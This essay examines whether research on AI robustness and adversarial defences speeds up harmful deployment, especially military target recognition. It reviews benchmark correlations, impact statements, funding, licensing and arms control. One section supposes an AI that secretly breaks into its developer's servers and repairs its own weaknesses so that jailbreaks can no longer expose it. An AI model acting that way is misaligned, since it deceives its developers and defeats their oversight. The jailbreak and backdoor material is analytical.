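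Hendrycks answered that commercial value differs from general capability, by which he meant broadly useful skills such as prediction, reasoning and planning. His main measure of general capability in vision was ImageNet accuracy, which robustness methods tend to reduce. If robustness methods became the best way to raise that accuracy, he said, capability researchers would rush to work on them and safety researchers should work on something else. He accepted that people are more likely to deploy a system they consider safe, but thought this did far less to hasten dangerous AI than direct work on capability.

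Christiano was not arguing against robustness research. He thought it would be a bad idea to avoid safety work merely because it also improved capability, and proposed judging a project by

value = safety progress − X × acceleration of AI

where X is how bad a unit of acceleration is compared with how good a unit of safety is. He compared a project that yields 1 unit of safety and no acceleration with one that yields 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration. The second is better when 10 − X > 1, so anyone who sets X below 9 should choose it. Hendrycks preferred a stricter rule in practice. Researchers are uncertain about their effects, have strong incentives to make models more powerful and can easily talk themselves into thinking that a side effect is worth it.

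Christiano's point about value matters more to the enabling argument than Hendrycks's point about capability. An army that buys a target detector wants it to be dependable and doesn't need it to reason or plan. A defence could make the detector a weapon that commanders trust without adding to its general capability. The loss of accuracy from such defences mainly deters operators who are rarely attacked, and researchers are trying to eliminate it.

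### What the robustness tests measure

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether scores on safety benchmarks simply rise as models become more capable. Hendrycks contributed the idea for the study. The team calculated one capability score for each of 26 chat models from its results on general tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and logic. This score captured about 71% of the differences between models. They then correlated the models' order on each safety test with their order on capability, where 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse. For images, they used accuracy on ImageNet as the capability score and compared 63 adversarially trained models.

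| Robustness test | What the models face | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that image models find difficult | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Reasoning questions that people wrote to fool earlier language models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, paraphrases and other changes | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar questions with stronger attacks | 45.8% |
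| GCG | Harmful requests followed by text from an automated search | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Harmful requests in templates that people wrote | −31.4% |
| TAP | Harmful requests that another language model refined | −42.8% |
| PGD | Photographs altered by up to 8 levels of 255 per value to raise the model's error | −41.8% |

Resistance to jailbreaks and to image changes calculated to fool a model had a low correlation with general capability, which the researchers defined as below 40%, and more capable models even tended to do somewhat worse. Hendrycks's claim holds up fairly well for these attacks but fails for older tests built from fixed sets of difficult examples. People wrote ANLI's questions, for example, to defeat the models of the time, and newer models do better on them largely because they are more capable. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a higher score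 on such a test and present it as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

These figures compare different models, so they don't show how a particular defence affects the model it protects. The jailbreaks were also prepared in advance and reused on every model, which is a weaker test than an attacker who adapts. The study did not measure whether robustness makes a product easier to deploy. Ren and colleagues doubt the argument that self-driving cars are rare because they are not robust enough, and that making them more robust would therefore add to their general capability. Their results are evidence against that conclusion for some kinds of robustness, but a lack of robustness could still be why self-driving cars are rare.

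Later results on image models mostly fit the same division. Larger models were more robust to the fixed distortions that Zimmerli and colleagues tested, while the best-defended models in Bunzel's comparison still lost accuracy on unaltered photographs.

Capability and resistance to jailbreaks could start to rise together in language models, even if neither causes the other, because developers now put their strongest safeguards on their most dangerous models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused far more requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. A repeat of the study on 2026 models might then find a positive correlation, but it would reflect developers' release rules more than robustness methods.

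### Critch's ranking

The AI researcher Andrew Critch was much less enthusiastic about robustness. In *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety* (2020), he scored research areas by how much they would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He gave robustness to unfamiliar conditions one of the lowest scores because he expected companies to use progress mostly to deploy more AI more quickly. He also thought researchers in the field rarely reflected on how society would use what they built. He gave much higher scores to work on holding AI developers accountable and on understanding how models reach their answers.

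Critch's reasoning is close to the enabling argument, though he was thinking more of AI products in general than of weapons. It applies well to robustness under unfamiliar conditions. A delivery company whose robots fail in snow will pay to fix them, so an independent researcher adds little except speed. The reasoning applies less clearly to robustness against attack, since few ordinary companies were willing to assign staff to it. A researcher who works on it may be doing work that companies would neglect, but the customers who care most include armed forces.

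His ranking also predates ChatGPT and the use of safeguards to block help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Applying his method today would require counting the misuse that robust safeguards prevent as well as the releases they make possible. A low ranking would not make an area worthless either, because a machine learning researcher may not be equally good at designing systems of accountability.

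### Should some weaknesses stay?

People may one day need to fool an AI that is working against them. If an AI had secretly broken into its developer's servers, investigators might use a jailbreak to make it admit this. Soldiers facing enemy drones could paint their vehicles with patterns that the drones' software misreads. Protesters already hope to fool police cameras in a similar way. On this view, researchers who make AI robust are giving up a useful defence before they know whether they will need it.

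This defence may not last long. An AI dangerous enough to deceive its developers might soon be able to find and repair its own weaknesses, and would have a strong reason to. Until then, criminals and hostile states could use the same weaknesses against well-behaved systems. RAND's attempt to hide a Jeep also suggests that painted patterns won't do much to hide vehicles from a drone high above.

A developer could try to remove every weakness except one, a secret input that makes the model shut down, and use cryptography so that nobody without the secret can find it. Robustness research would then be compatible with deliberate weakness. But anyone who stole the secret could shut down every copy of the model. The secret input would also protect only people who knew it, and a government that uses the model to watch protesters is unlikely to tell them the secret.

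Deliberately leaving a model vulnerable therefore seems most useful while a developer is testing it internally, when investigators can try to fool it and outsiders can't. This is a stronger reason to test models before hardening them than to leave them vulnerable after release.

### Would you share it with an enemy?

Anyone who thinks robustness is good whatever its use should be willing to share it with a rival state. The United States did something similar in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain that both sides could see the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without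 revealing weapon secrets.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that such transfers depend partly on how complex the technology is. A rival can understand a simple device from a general description, but a complicated one requires experts from both sides to work closely together, which takes trust and may reveal how the weapons work.

Robustness research includes both general methods and knowledge of specific systems. The formula for adversarial training fits on one line and has been public since 2017. Hardening a particular radar or drone takes detailed knowledge of that system, which rivals would not want each other's engineers to have.

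Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks when rivals work together on AI safety:

- the research makes AI in general more capable
- it helps the rival more than it helps the state that shares it
- it reveals sensitive information
- it gives the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The first risk they describe includes the possibility that a safety advance makes systems more suitable for deployment, which is the enabling argument's claim about robustness. They add that this could be a reason not to do some research at all, even without a partner.

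They judge verification (ways to confirm what someone claims about an AI system) and common protocols (such as standards for reporting accidents) easier to share than the other areas. Shared infrastructure and joint testing of models are harder. They don't compare robustness research as a separate area, but certified robustness falls under verification. A method that only checks a certificate would be safer to share than a method for making a weapon's software harder to fool.

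RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also uses the nuclear locks as a precedent. It suggests that the United States may want to make Chinese AI safer to protect itself, but warns against also making it more capable. It suggests that the safer choice may be to discuss risk management and incident reporting and avoid technical matters. That would rule out most joint work on robustness.

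The comparison with nuclear locks has an important limit, because a defence against adversarial examples may make a weapon more effective as well as safer. It could stop a rival's drone from mistaking a bus for a tank, but it could also stop soldiers from hiding a real tank from the drone. A nuclear lock prevents a weapon from going off when its owner does not want it to, but does not help the weapon hit its target.

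Each government could therefore ask whether it would want the other side's system to be harder to fool. It probably would for software that warns of incoming missiles, because a false alarm could start a war neither side wants. Each country would also benefit if the other's chatbots reliably refused to help terrorists make biological weapons. Few governments would want this for drones that hunt their own troops. If the same method makes all three harder to fool, a state can't share it for the warning system and keep it out of the drones. It could still share test results, or standards for how much evidence a warning system needs before anyone acts on it.

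Researchers already share most of this work. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese scientists collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the most common foreign partner for American researchers on AI safety. IBM and Baidu have both released public robustness toolboxes. To keep robustness methods from its rivals, a government would have to restrict work that scientists now publish freely. If other governments did the same, its own civilian developers would lose access to foreign improvements.

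The more sensitive exchanges, about particular military systems, depend on trust between governments, which has become scarce even on nuclear security. The United States and China opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026, but only for unofficial talks.

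## Should robustness researchers weigh the uses of their work?

Most robustness researchers who write about the consequences of their work treat robustness as good wherever people use it. The best evidence comes from 2020, when NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, first required a broader impact statement and told authors to discuss both the good and bad social consequences their work might have. *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) examined that year's statements about attacks and defences.

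### What authors wrote in 2020

The team searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for fragments such as "adversar", "robust", "poison" and "attack". They found 154 candidates and kept the 91 in which an adversary tries to interfere with how a model works. These covered adversarial examples, tampering with training data, theft of models, and defences against all three.

The four researchers read most of the conference's 16 spotlight papers, noted recurring assumptions and turned them into questions. All four then answered the questions for each spotlight paper, and two researchers, assigned at random, answered them for each of the other 75 papers. They settled disagreements by discussion.

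| Finding | Papers |
|---|---|
| Included an impact statement | 88 of 91 |
| Mainly restated conclusions or plans for future work | 58 of 88 |
| Treated robustness as good in itself | 62 of 88 (11 did not, 15 unclear) |
| Treated attackers as bad and defenders as good | 38 of 88 (8 did not, 42 unclear) |
| Mentioned any negative effect | 45 of 88 |
| Mentioned security risks | 23 of 88 |
| Mentioned harms to society other than security risks | 13 of 88 |
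| Mentioned harms of the wider field | 13 of 88 |
| Mentioned environmental harm | 5 of 88 |
| Gave an example of how people might use the work | 36 of 88 |
| Discussed the ethics of doing the research | 5 of 88 |
| Had military funding | 32 of 91 |
| Had other government funding | 60 of 91 |
| Had industry funding | 28 of 91 |

The security risk authors raised most often was the misuse of published attacks. Few considered the misuse of defences. Authors who gave examples of uses mostly chose self-driving cars and healthcare, where hardly anyone would object to a more robust system.

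The study covers one conference in the first year that these statements were required, when authors had little practice writing them. The statements were short, and about two thirds mostly repeated the paper. An author who wrote nothing about surveillance may still have thought about it. The sample also includes some statistical theory, such as work on estimating averages from data with extreme values, whose authors may have had little to say about uses.

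The coding required judgement, and the coders were not neutral, since two of them had co-written the 2020 paper that defends protesters who fool face recognition. The coders report no measure of how often they disagreed before discussing a paper, but they dropped one question, on whether authors saw technology as neutral, because they could not answer it reliably.

"Good in itself" may also be too strong a label for the 62 papers. Albert and colleagues note that authors in this group often called robustness a precondition for using AI in safety-critical settings. An author who wants robust models to prevent car crashes values robustness as a means to safety. The figure is better evidence that most authors did not consider whether robustness could be harmful in some settings than that they would want it in every setting.

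Albert and colleagues also conclude that these values discourage researchers from building attacks for good purposes, such as tools for protesters. The statements can't establish this because they don't show which projects researchers rejected or why. Researchers may also avoid such tools because the tools quickly stop working, as face cloaking did.

The study does not compare military-funded papers with the rest, so it can't show whether the money affected the authors' views. At least two DARPA-funded papers state that the effects of robustness depend on its use. One is *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020). The other introduced a defence called DVERGE, and Albert and colleagues quote it as an example of the minority view.

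### From a statement to a checklist

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a question in the checklist that authors complete when they submit a paper. ICML, another leading conference, began requiring a statement in 2024 but supplied a stock sentence for authors who see no consequences worth highlighting.

The 2025 NeurIPS checklist, which Zimmerli and colleagues attach to their study of 36 image models, includes a question on whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. Its guidance lists three kinds of harm for authors to consider: those that arise when a technology works correctly and people use it as intended, those that arise when it gives incorrect results, and those from misuse. The first two are intended-use harm and failure harm, so an author who followed the guidance would have to consider both sides of the enabling argument.

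However, the guidance also excuses authors whose work has no direct path to a harmful application. Its example is a general method for training neural networks, whose inventors need not mention that it could help people make deepfakes faster. A defence tested on aerial photographs of tanks would presumably need a discussion of harmful uses, but one that works on any image might not. The exemption therefore covers the methods that the largest number of harmful users could adopt. But it also spares theorists from guessing about remote uses, which would add to the repetitive statements that filled the 2020 papers.

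Zimmerli and colleagues answered that the question did not apply because their work had no direct impacts. Yet in their introduction they describe adversarial weakness as a fundamental obstacle to using neural networks in safety-critical settings, and they mention self-driving cars and filtering harmful content. If their findings help developers choose more robust models for those uses, the work will have an indirect impact.

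Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025) answered yes in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*. They studied networks that process linked records, such as those used in drug design and online recommendations, and found that changing a network's starting values could greatly improve its resistance to attack without reducing its accuracy on ordinary data. In the paper's checklist, they wrote that they had described the harm attacks can do, and that their work "should rather have a positive impact on the society". This addresses the harm from attacks but not the uses of robust models. Those uses matter more for this defence than for most, because it can avoid the loss of accuracy that is one of the main things discouraging operators from adopting robust models.

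These two papers show that authors could still meet the requirement in 2025 without considering who might use a defence, though they are too few to show how the whole field responds.

### One defence, two users

Suppose a researcher discovers a general defence that works equally well on medical scans and on a drone's target recognition. The two users would not benefit equally, because they face different numbers of attacks.

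Suppose a hospital and a drone each use a model that is 95% accurate on ordinary images but is always fooled by an attack. A defence restores 95% accuracy on attacked images without lowering it on the rest. If one in 1,000 of the hospital's scans is attacked, its overall accuracy rises by about 0.1 percentage points. If one in ten of the objects the drone sees is attacked, its accuracy rises by 9.5 points. If the defence instead leaves accuracy at 93% on all images, attacked or not, the hospital does worse with it, while the drone still gains 7.5 points. The attack rates are invented, and a point of accuracy may be worth far more in a hospital than on a drone. But a researcher can't assume that a method that suits both users will do equal good in both places.

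In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained several networks to work as a group, each with different weaknesses. An attack that fooled one network fooled another only 3% to 6% of the time, compared with more than 60% under earlier methods. They wrote in their impact statement that no machine learning technique for improving robustness "can be applied only to positive-impact applications", however one defines positive.

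The mathematics of some defences supports them. Montasser and colleagues studied a procedure that can turn any ordinary learning method into a robust one. As in adversarial training, the goal is a classifier that withstands the worst permitted change to each input. U(x) is the set of altered versions that an attacker may substitute for an input x. The procedure repeatedly runs the ordinary method on selected training examples, concentrates on the altered inputs that earlier attempts got wrong, and combines the results by majority vote. If m is the number of training examples and |U| the largest number of alterations permitted for any input, the number of runs grows no faster than roughly

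(log m + log |U|)²

Allowing a million alterations instead of a thousand therefore raises this limit by less than a factor of four. The proof assumes that a perfectly robust classifier exists, and it is still far from a practical tool. But it doesn't restrict what x or U(x) represents, so the inputs could be scans with added noise or trucks with metal reflectors.

Montasser and colleagues wrote that they hoped to help with healthcare and transport, and that the consequences would depend mainly on how people used the technology. Their intentions may have guided their choice of problem but do not limit who can use the theorem.

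In the example of the scanner and the drone, Yang's claim is true by assumption, but the researcher still has something to weigh. If nobody can separate the good uses from the bad, the researcher has to judge them together, and whether publication does more good than harm could vary from one defence to another.

Albert and colleagues add that a method can be general without being neutral, since it may help some users more than others. They argue that machine learning tends to favour organisations with large amounts of data and computing power. DVERGE takes about as much training as adversarial training does, so an army can use it more easily than a small clinic can.

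**Security is worth having for its own sake.** In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) drew on their study of deployed Microsoft systems with millions of users. They acknowledged that their advice could make it harder to resist harmful systems, such as face recognition used for illegitimate surveillance, but they called the security of software "a goal in and of itself" and expected it to bring many more benefits than harms.

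The second part of that sentence is a forecast, and the researcher with the new defence would need a reason to believe it. Ordinary software security supports it fairly well, because fixing a flaw in a phone or browser protects the owner. But robust AI protects whoever operates the system. A patient shares the hospital's interest in a correct diagnosis, while a person the drone is looking for gains nothing from a drone that is harder to fool, and loses a chance to escape if the operator has the wrong target.

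The first part of the sentence doesn't settle the question either, because someone can value security for its own sake and still think that a particular harm outweighs it. Evtimov and colleagues evidently care about things besides security, since they call some AI systems "malign" and regret that their advice might protect those systems.

**Technical work changes who has power.** In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway argued that cryptography rearranges power because it determines who can do what and who can read whose messages. He thought this made the work political whether or not cryptographers wanted it to be, and he urged colleagues to develop tools that protect ordinary people from mass surveillance.

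Applying his argument to the new defence means considering who would otherwise have fooled the system. In the hospital, they are mostly fraudsters, and few people would object to stopping them. On the battlefield, they are the people the drone is targeting, and the defence gives the drone's operator power over them. Robustness in surveillance or weapons tends to strengthen states against individuals, whereas encryption often protects individuals from states.

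However, a shift of power towards a state is not always bad, because the people trying to fool the drone may be soldiers invading its operator's country. Researchers can use Rogaway's argument to see what to look at, but to judge the defence they still have to consider who is likely to use it and against whom.

In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), the philosopher Heather Douglas argued that scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent about the foreseeable consequences of their work. A reckless person knowingly takes an unreasonable risk, and a negligent one fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. In her view, the value of knowledge does not exempt scientists from this duty. They can hand part of it to others, such as an ethics board, but only if they give up some of their freedom to decide what to study.

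Robustness researchers can foresee military use of their work, since several teams mentioned it in print in 2020 and armed forces openly fund the field. By Douglas's standard, the researcher with the new defence must therefore consider the drone. Publication would be reckless only if the risk were unreasonable given the expected benefits and what would have happened anyway. Publishing adds little risk if another group was about to publish the same method, but a defence far ahead of the field would require more thought.

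The NeurIPS checklist still leaves researchers with the duty to weigh the uses of their work, because they largely judge its effects themselves. A review board with the power to demand changes could take over more of that duty, but it would also slow publication and might block useful work.

**Weapons research is wrong.** In *Designed to Kill* (2012), the philosopher John Forge makes the most demanding argument, that scientists should not do research aimed at creating or improving weapons, even for a country with a just cause. He reasons that a design outlasts the war it was made for, and its inventors can't control who will use it later or against whom.

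For Forge, much depends on the aim of the research. An engineer who adapts the defence to a drone is doing weapons research, while a researcher who develops it for scans is not. His argument therefore applies clearly to the engineer but much less clearly to the researcher whose work the engineer used. A DARPA-funded project that tests its method only on photographs of animals falls somewhere between the two.

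Many people would reject Forge's conclusion, because a country under attack needs weapons and someone has to design them. Ronald Arkin would add that more reliable weapons could spare civilians. Forge's concern about later use still applies to a general defence, because it would probably remain useful for longer than any particular drone.

Douglas's standard seems the most useful for the researcher in this example. It rules out ignoring a use they can easily foresee, but doesn't require them to predict every use or reject all military work. Evtimov and colleagues meet much of that standard, since they name a harmful use and explain why they expect the benefits to be greater. They disagree with their critics mainly about the size of the harms and benefits.

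### Choosing the attacker

Researchers have more reason to weigh the uses of a defence if they can change who benefits from it. They can do so most easily before the work begins, when they choose a threat model.

Evtimov and colleagues recommend first asking who might want to abuse a system, what those people can do and what they would gain. They aim to make attacking a system take far more resources than defending it, since perfect security is usually impossible. They found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the system, so they suggest that a system stop responding after several suspicious inputs.

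A defence against attacks that need many queries would help an online service that a fraudster can query thousands of times. It would do little for a drone, because an enemy cannot query it that way and relies on paint or netting instead. Software that rejects recorded or artificial voices would protect people who control their bank accounts or homes by speech, while research on patterns that remain visible from the air would be far more useful to an army.

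Other defences help both groups. Evtimov and colleagues noticed that physical attacks on video often work in some frames and fail in others, and suggested treating this inconsistency as a warning sign. Both self-driving cars and drones could use that warning. A researcher who wants to favour civilian users would therefore do better to look for attacks that only civilians face than to look for a civilian example of a general problem.

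Researchers may lose little by making this choice. Evtimov and colleagues argue that most real attackers can't make the small pixel changes that dominate academic research and have no reason to limit themselves to such changes. A threat model based on fraud or voice assistants could be more realistic and less useful for weapons. Defenses built for it would still sometimes protect a harmful operator, since a police force may also offer its officers an online search service.

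### Declining military money

Rogaway urged cryptographers to think hard before accepting military funding. Refusing it would keep a researcher from working directly for an army, which matters on Forge's view. But if the researcher then publishes the same defence with civilian funding, the army can still use it for free.

Refusing military funding could make more difference by changing which problems people study. Military funders tend to choose military threat models, and Albert and colleagues suggest that funding can influence a field's priorities even when it doesn't lead directly to weapons. About 35% of the papers they examined had military funding. If many of the researchers who receive it refused together, some projects might shrink or end, but others could get money from civilian agencies and companies, which already funded many of the papers. A single refusal would more likely send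 the grant to another laboratory.

Civilians would share the loss, since they also use software developed with that money. The 2020 figures can't show how much of the work would have continued, since many papers had several funders.

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that classified projects can restrict what scientists publish and whom they work with. Military programmes may also absorb civilian researchers without clearly telling them or giving them a way to leave. Researchers could respond by accepting defence money only for work they are free to publish. This would protect the openness of science, but the armed forces could still use the results.

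### Limiting release and attaching conditions

Researchers could publish the idea behind a defence and keep the code or trained model private. But this might delay the wrong users, because an army or its contractors can hire engineers to rebuild the software from the paper, whereas a hospital may depend on a version that already works. Keeping the idea secret would affect both, but it would also prevent other researchers from finding its flaws, which is a serious loss in a field where outsiders have broken so many published defences.

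Limited release makes more sense for a tool built for a particular harmful use than for a general method. If a team has trained a detector to recognise camouflaged vehicles, withholding it keeps it from armies without depriving hospitals of anything they want. To limit the release of a general method, the researcher would have to decide whom to trust with it, and access would probably favour well-known institutions in rich countries.

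A licence can instead allow everyone to have the software but forbid certain uses. Meta's Llama language models show how this can fail. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a tool called ChatBIT on a Llama model. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the army had no permission. Days later, Meta announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' list of military AI systems includes both ChatBIT and Defense Llama, a version the American company Scale AI made for military planning.

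Meta had little chance of enforcing its licence against an army, so the Chinese researchers could ignore it. The company was also free to change its terms, which is why the American agencies could get permission. Licence conditions may still influence businesses that fear lawsuits, such as a camera maker or a small defence contractor. But the conditions apply to code and models, so they usually don't bind an engineer who writes new software from a published formula.

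Robotics has the same gap between pledges and open software. In 2022, Boston Dynamics, Open Robotics and four other companies promised not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so. Open Robotics maintained the Robot Operating System, which is free and widely used, and the US Army had already supported a military version of it. The pledge could affect what the companies sold and whom they helped, but it could not revoke the permission everyone already had to adapt the software.

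### Supporting arms control

Arms control is the option best suited to general methods, because a rule about weapons can apply to a drone but not to a hospital, even when both use the same defence. Researchers can publish the defence, and governments can restrict what armed forces do with it.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want AI researchers to help write such rules and remain involved as governments apply them. They include scientists at Harvard and a co-author at the US Army War College. They propose extra oversight for a military system that meets two criteria:

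1. It needs AI to function, and the AI poses particular risks, such as misidentifying targets, escalating a conflict unpredictably or performing badly in unfamiliar surroundings.
2. The AI contributes to decisions or advice about the use of lethal force, with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a human supervises it.

Definitions based on "full autonomy" would miss many systems already in use. Some attack drones can switch between waiting for a person's approval and acting alone, and planning software can influence a strike without carrying it out. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 military systems, 14 of them described as deployed. The list includes Maven, which proposes targets for people to check. A target-recognition drone would probably meet both criteria, while a medical scanner would fail the second.

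The first criterion has a weakness that robustness researchers should notice, because it depends largely on the ways AI can fail. If a new defence made a drone dependable in unfamiliar surroundings and against deception, its maker could argue that the drone no longer posed those risks and needed less oversight. A weapon that kills exactly the people its operator wants to kill might then escape the extra scrutiny. Regulators could prevent this by applying the second criterion alone, or by adding limits on permitted targets, as the ICRC wants to do.

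The proposal could also make weapons more usable. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want better testing standards, and give the example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Robustness research would help a manufacturer pass such tests. Fewer civilians might die by mistake, but commanders would also have a stronger reason to trust the weapon. A researcher who opposes all weapons that choose their own targets would therefore need to argue for a ban as well as better tests.

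Researchers can contribute knowledge that diplomats often lack by explaining which failures a test would miss and showing that a supposedly dependable system still has a weakness. Simmons-Edler and colleagues believe that uncertainty about military AI leads governments to overestimate what it can do and to invest for fear of falling behind. Honest reports of failure might reduce that pressure, although engineers would also learn from them what to repair.

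The authors acknowledge a professional interest in the outcome. They fear that without rules on the weapons themselves, governments will restrict publication, travel and international cooperation because civilian AI is so easy to adapt for war. Such rules could reduce the temptation to control the research.

Supporting arms control changes who benefits only if governments agree on rules and obey them. International talks are continuing, and some of the countries most able to build these weapons oppose a binding treaty. A researcher who publishes the defence now would be relying on limits that may not exist when a drone first uses it. A researcher can choose a civilian threat model without waiting for any government.
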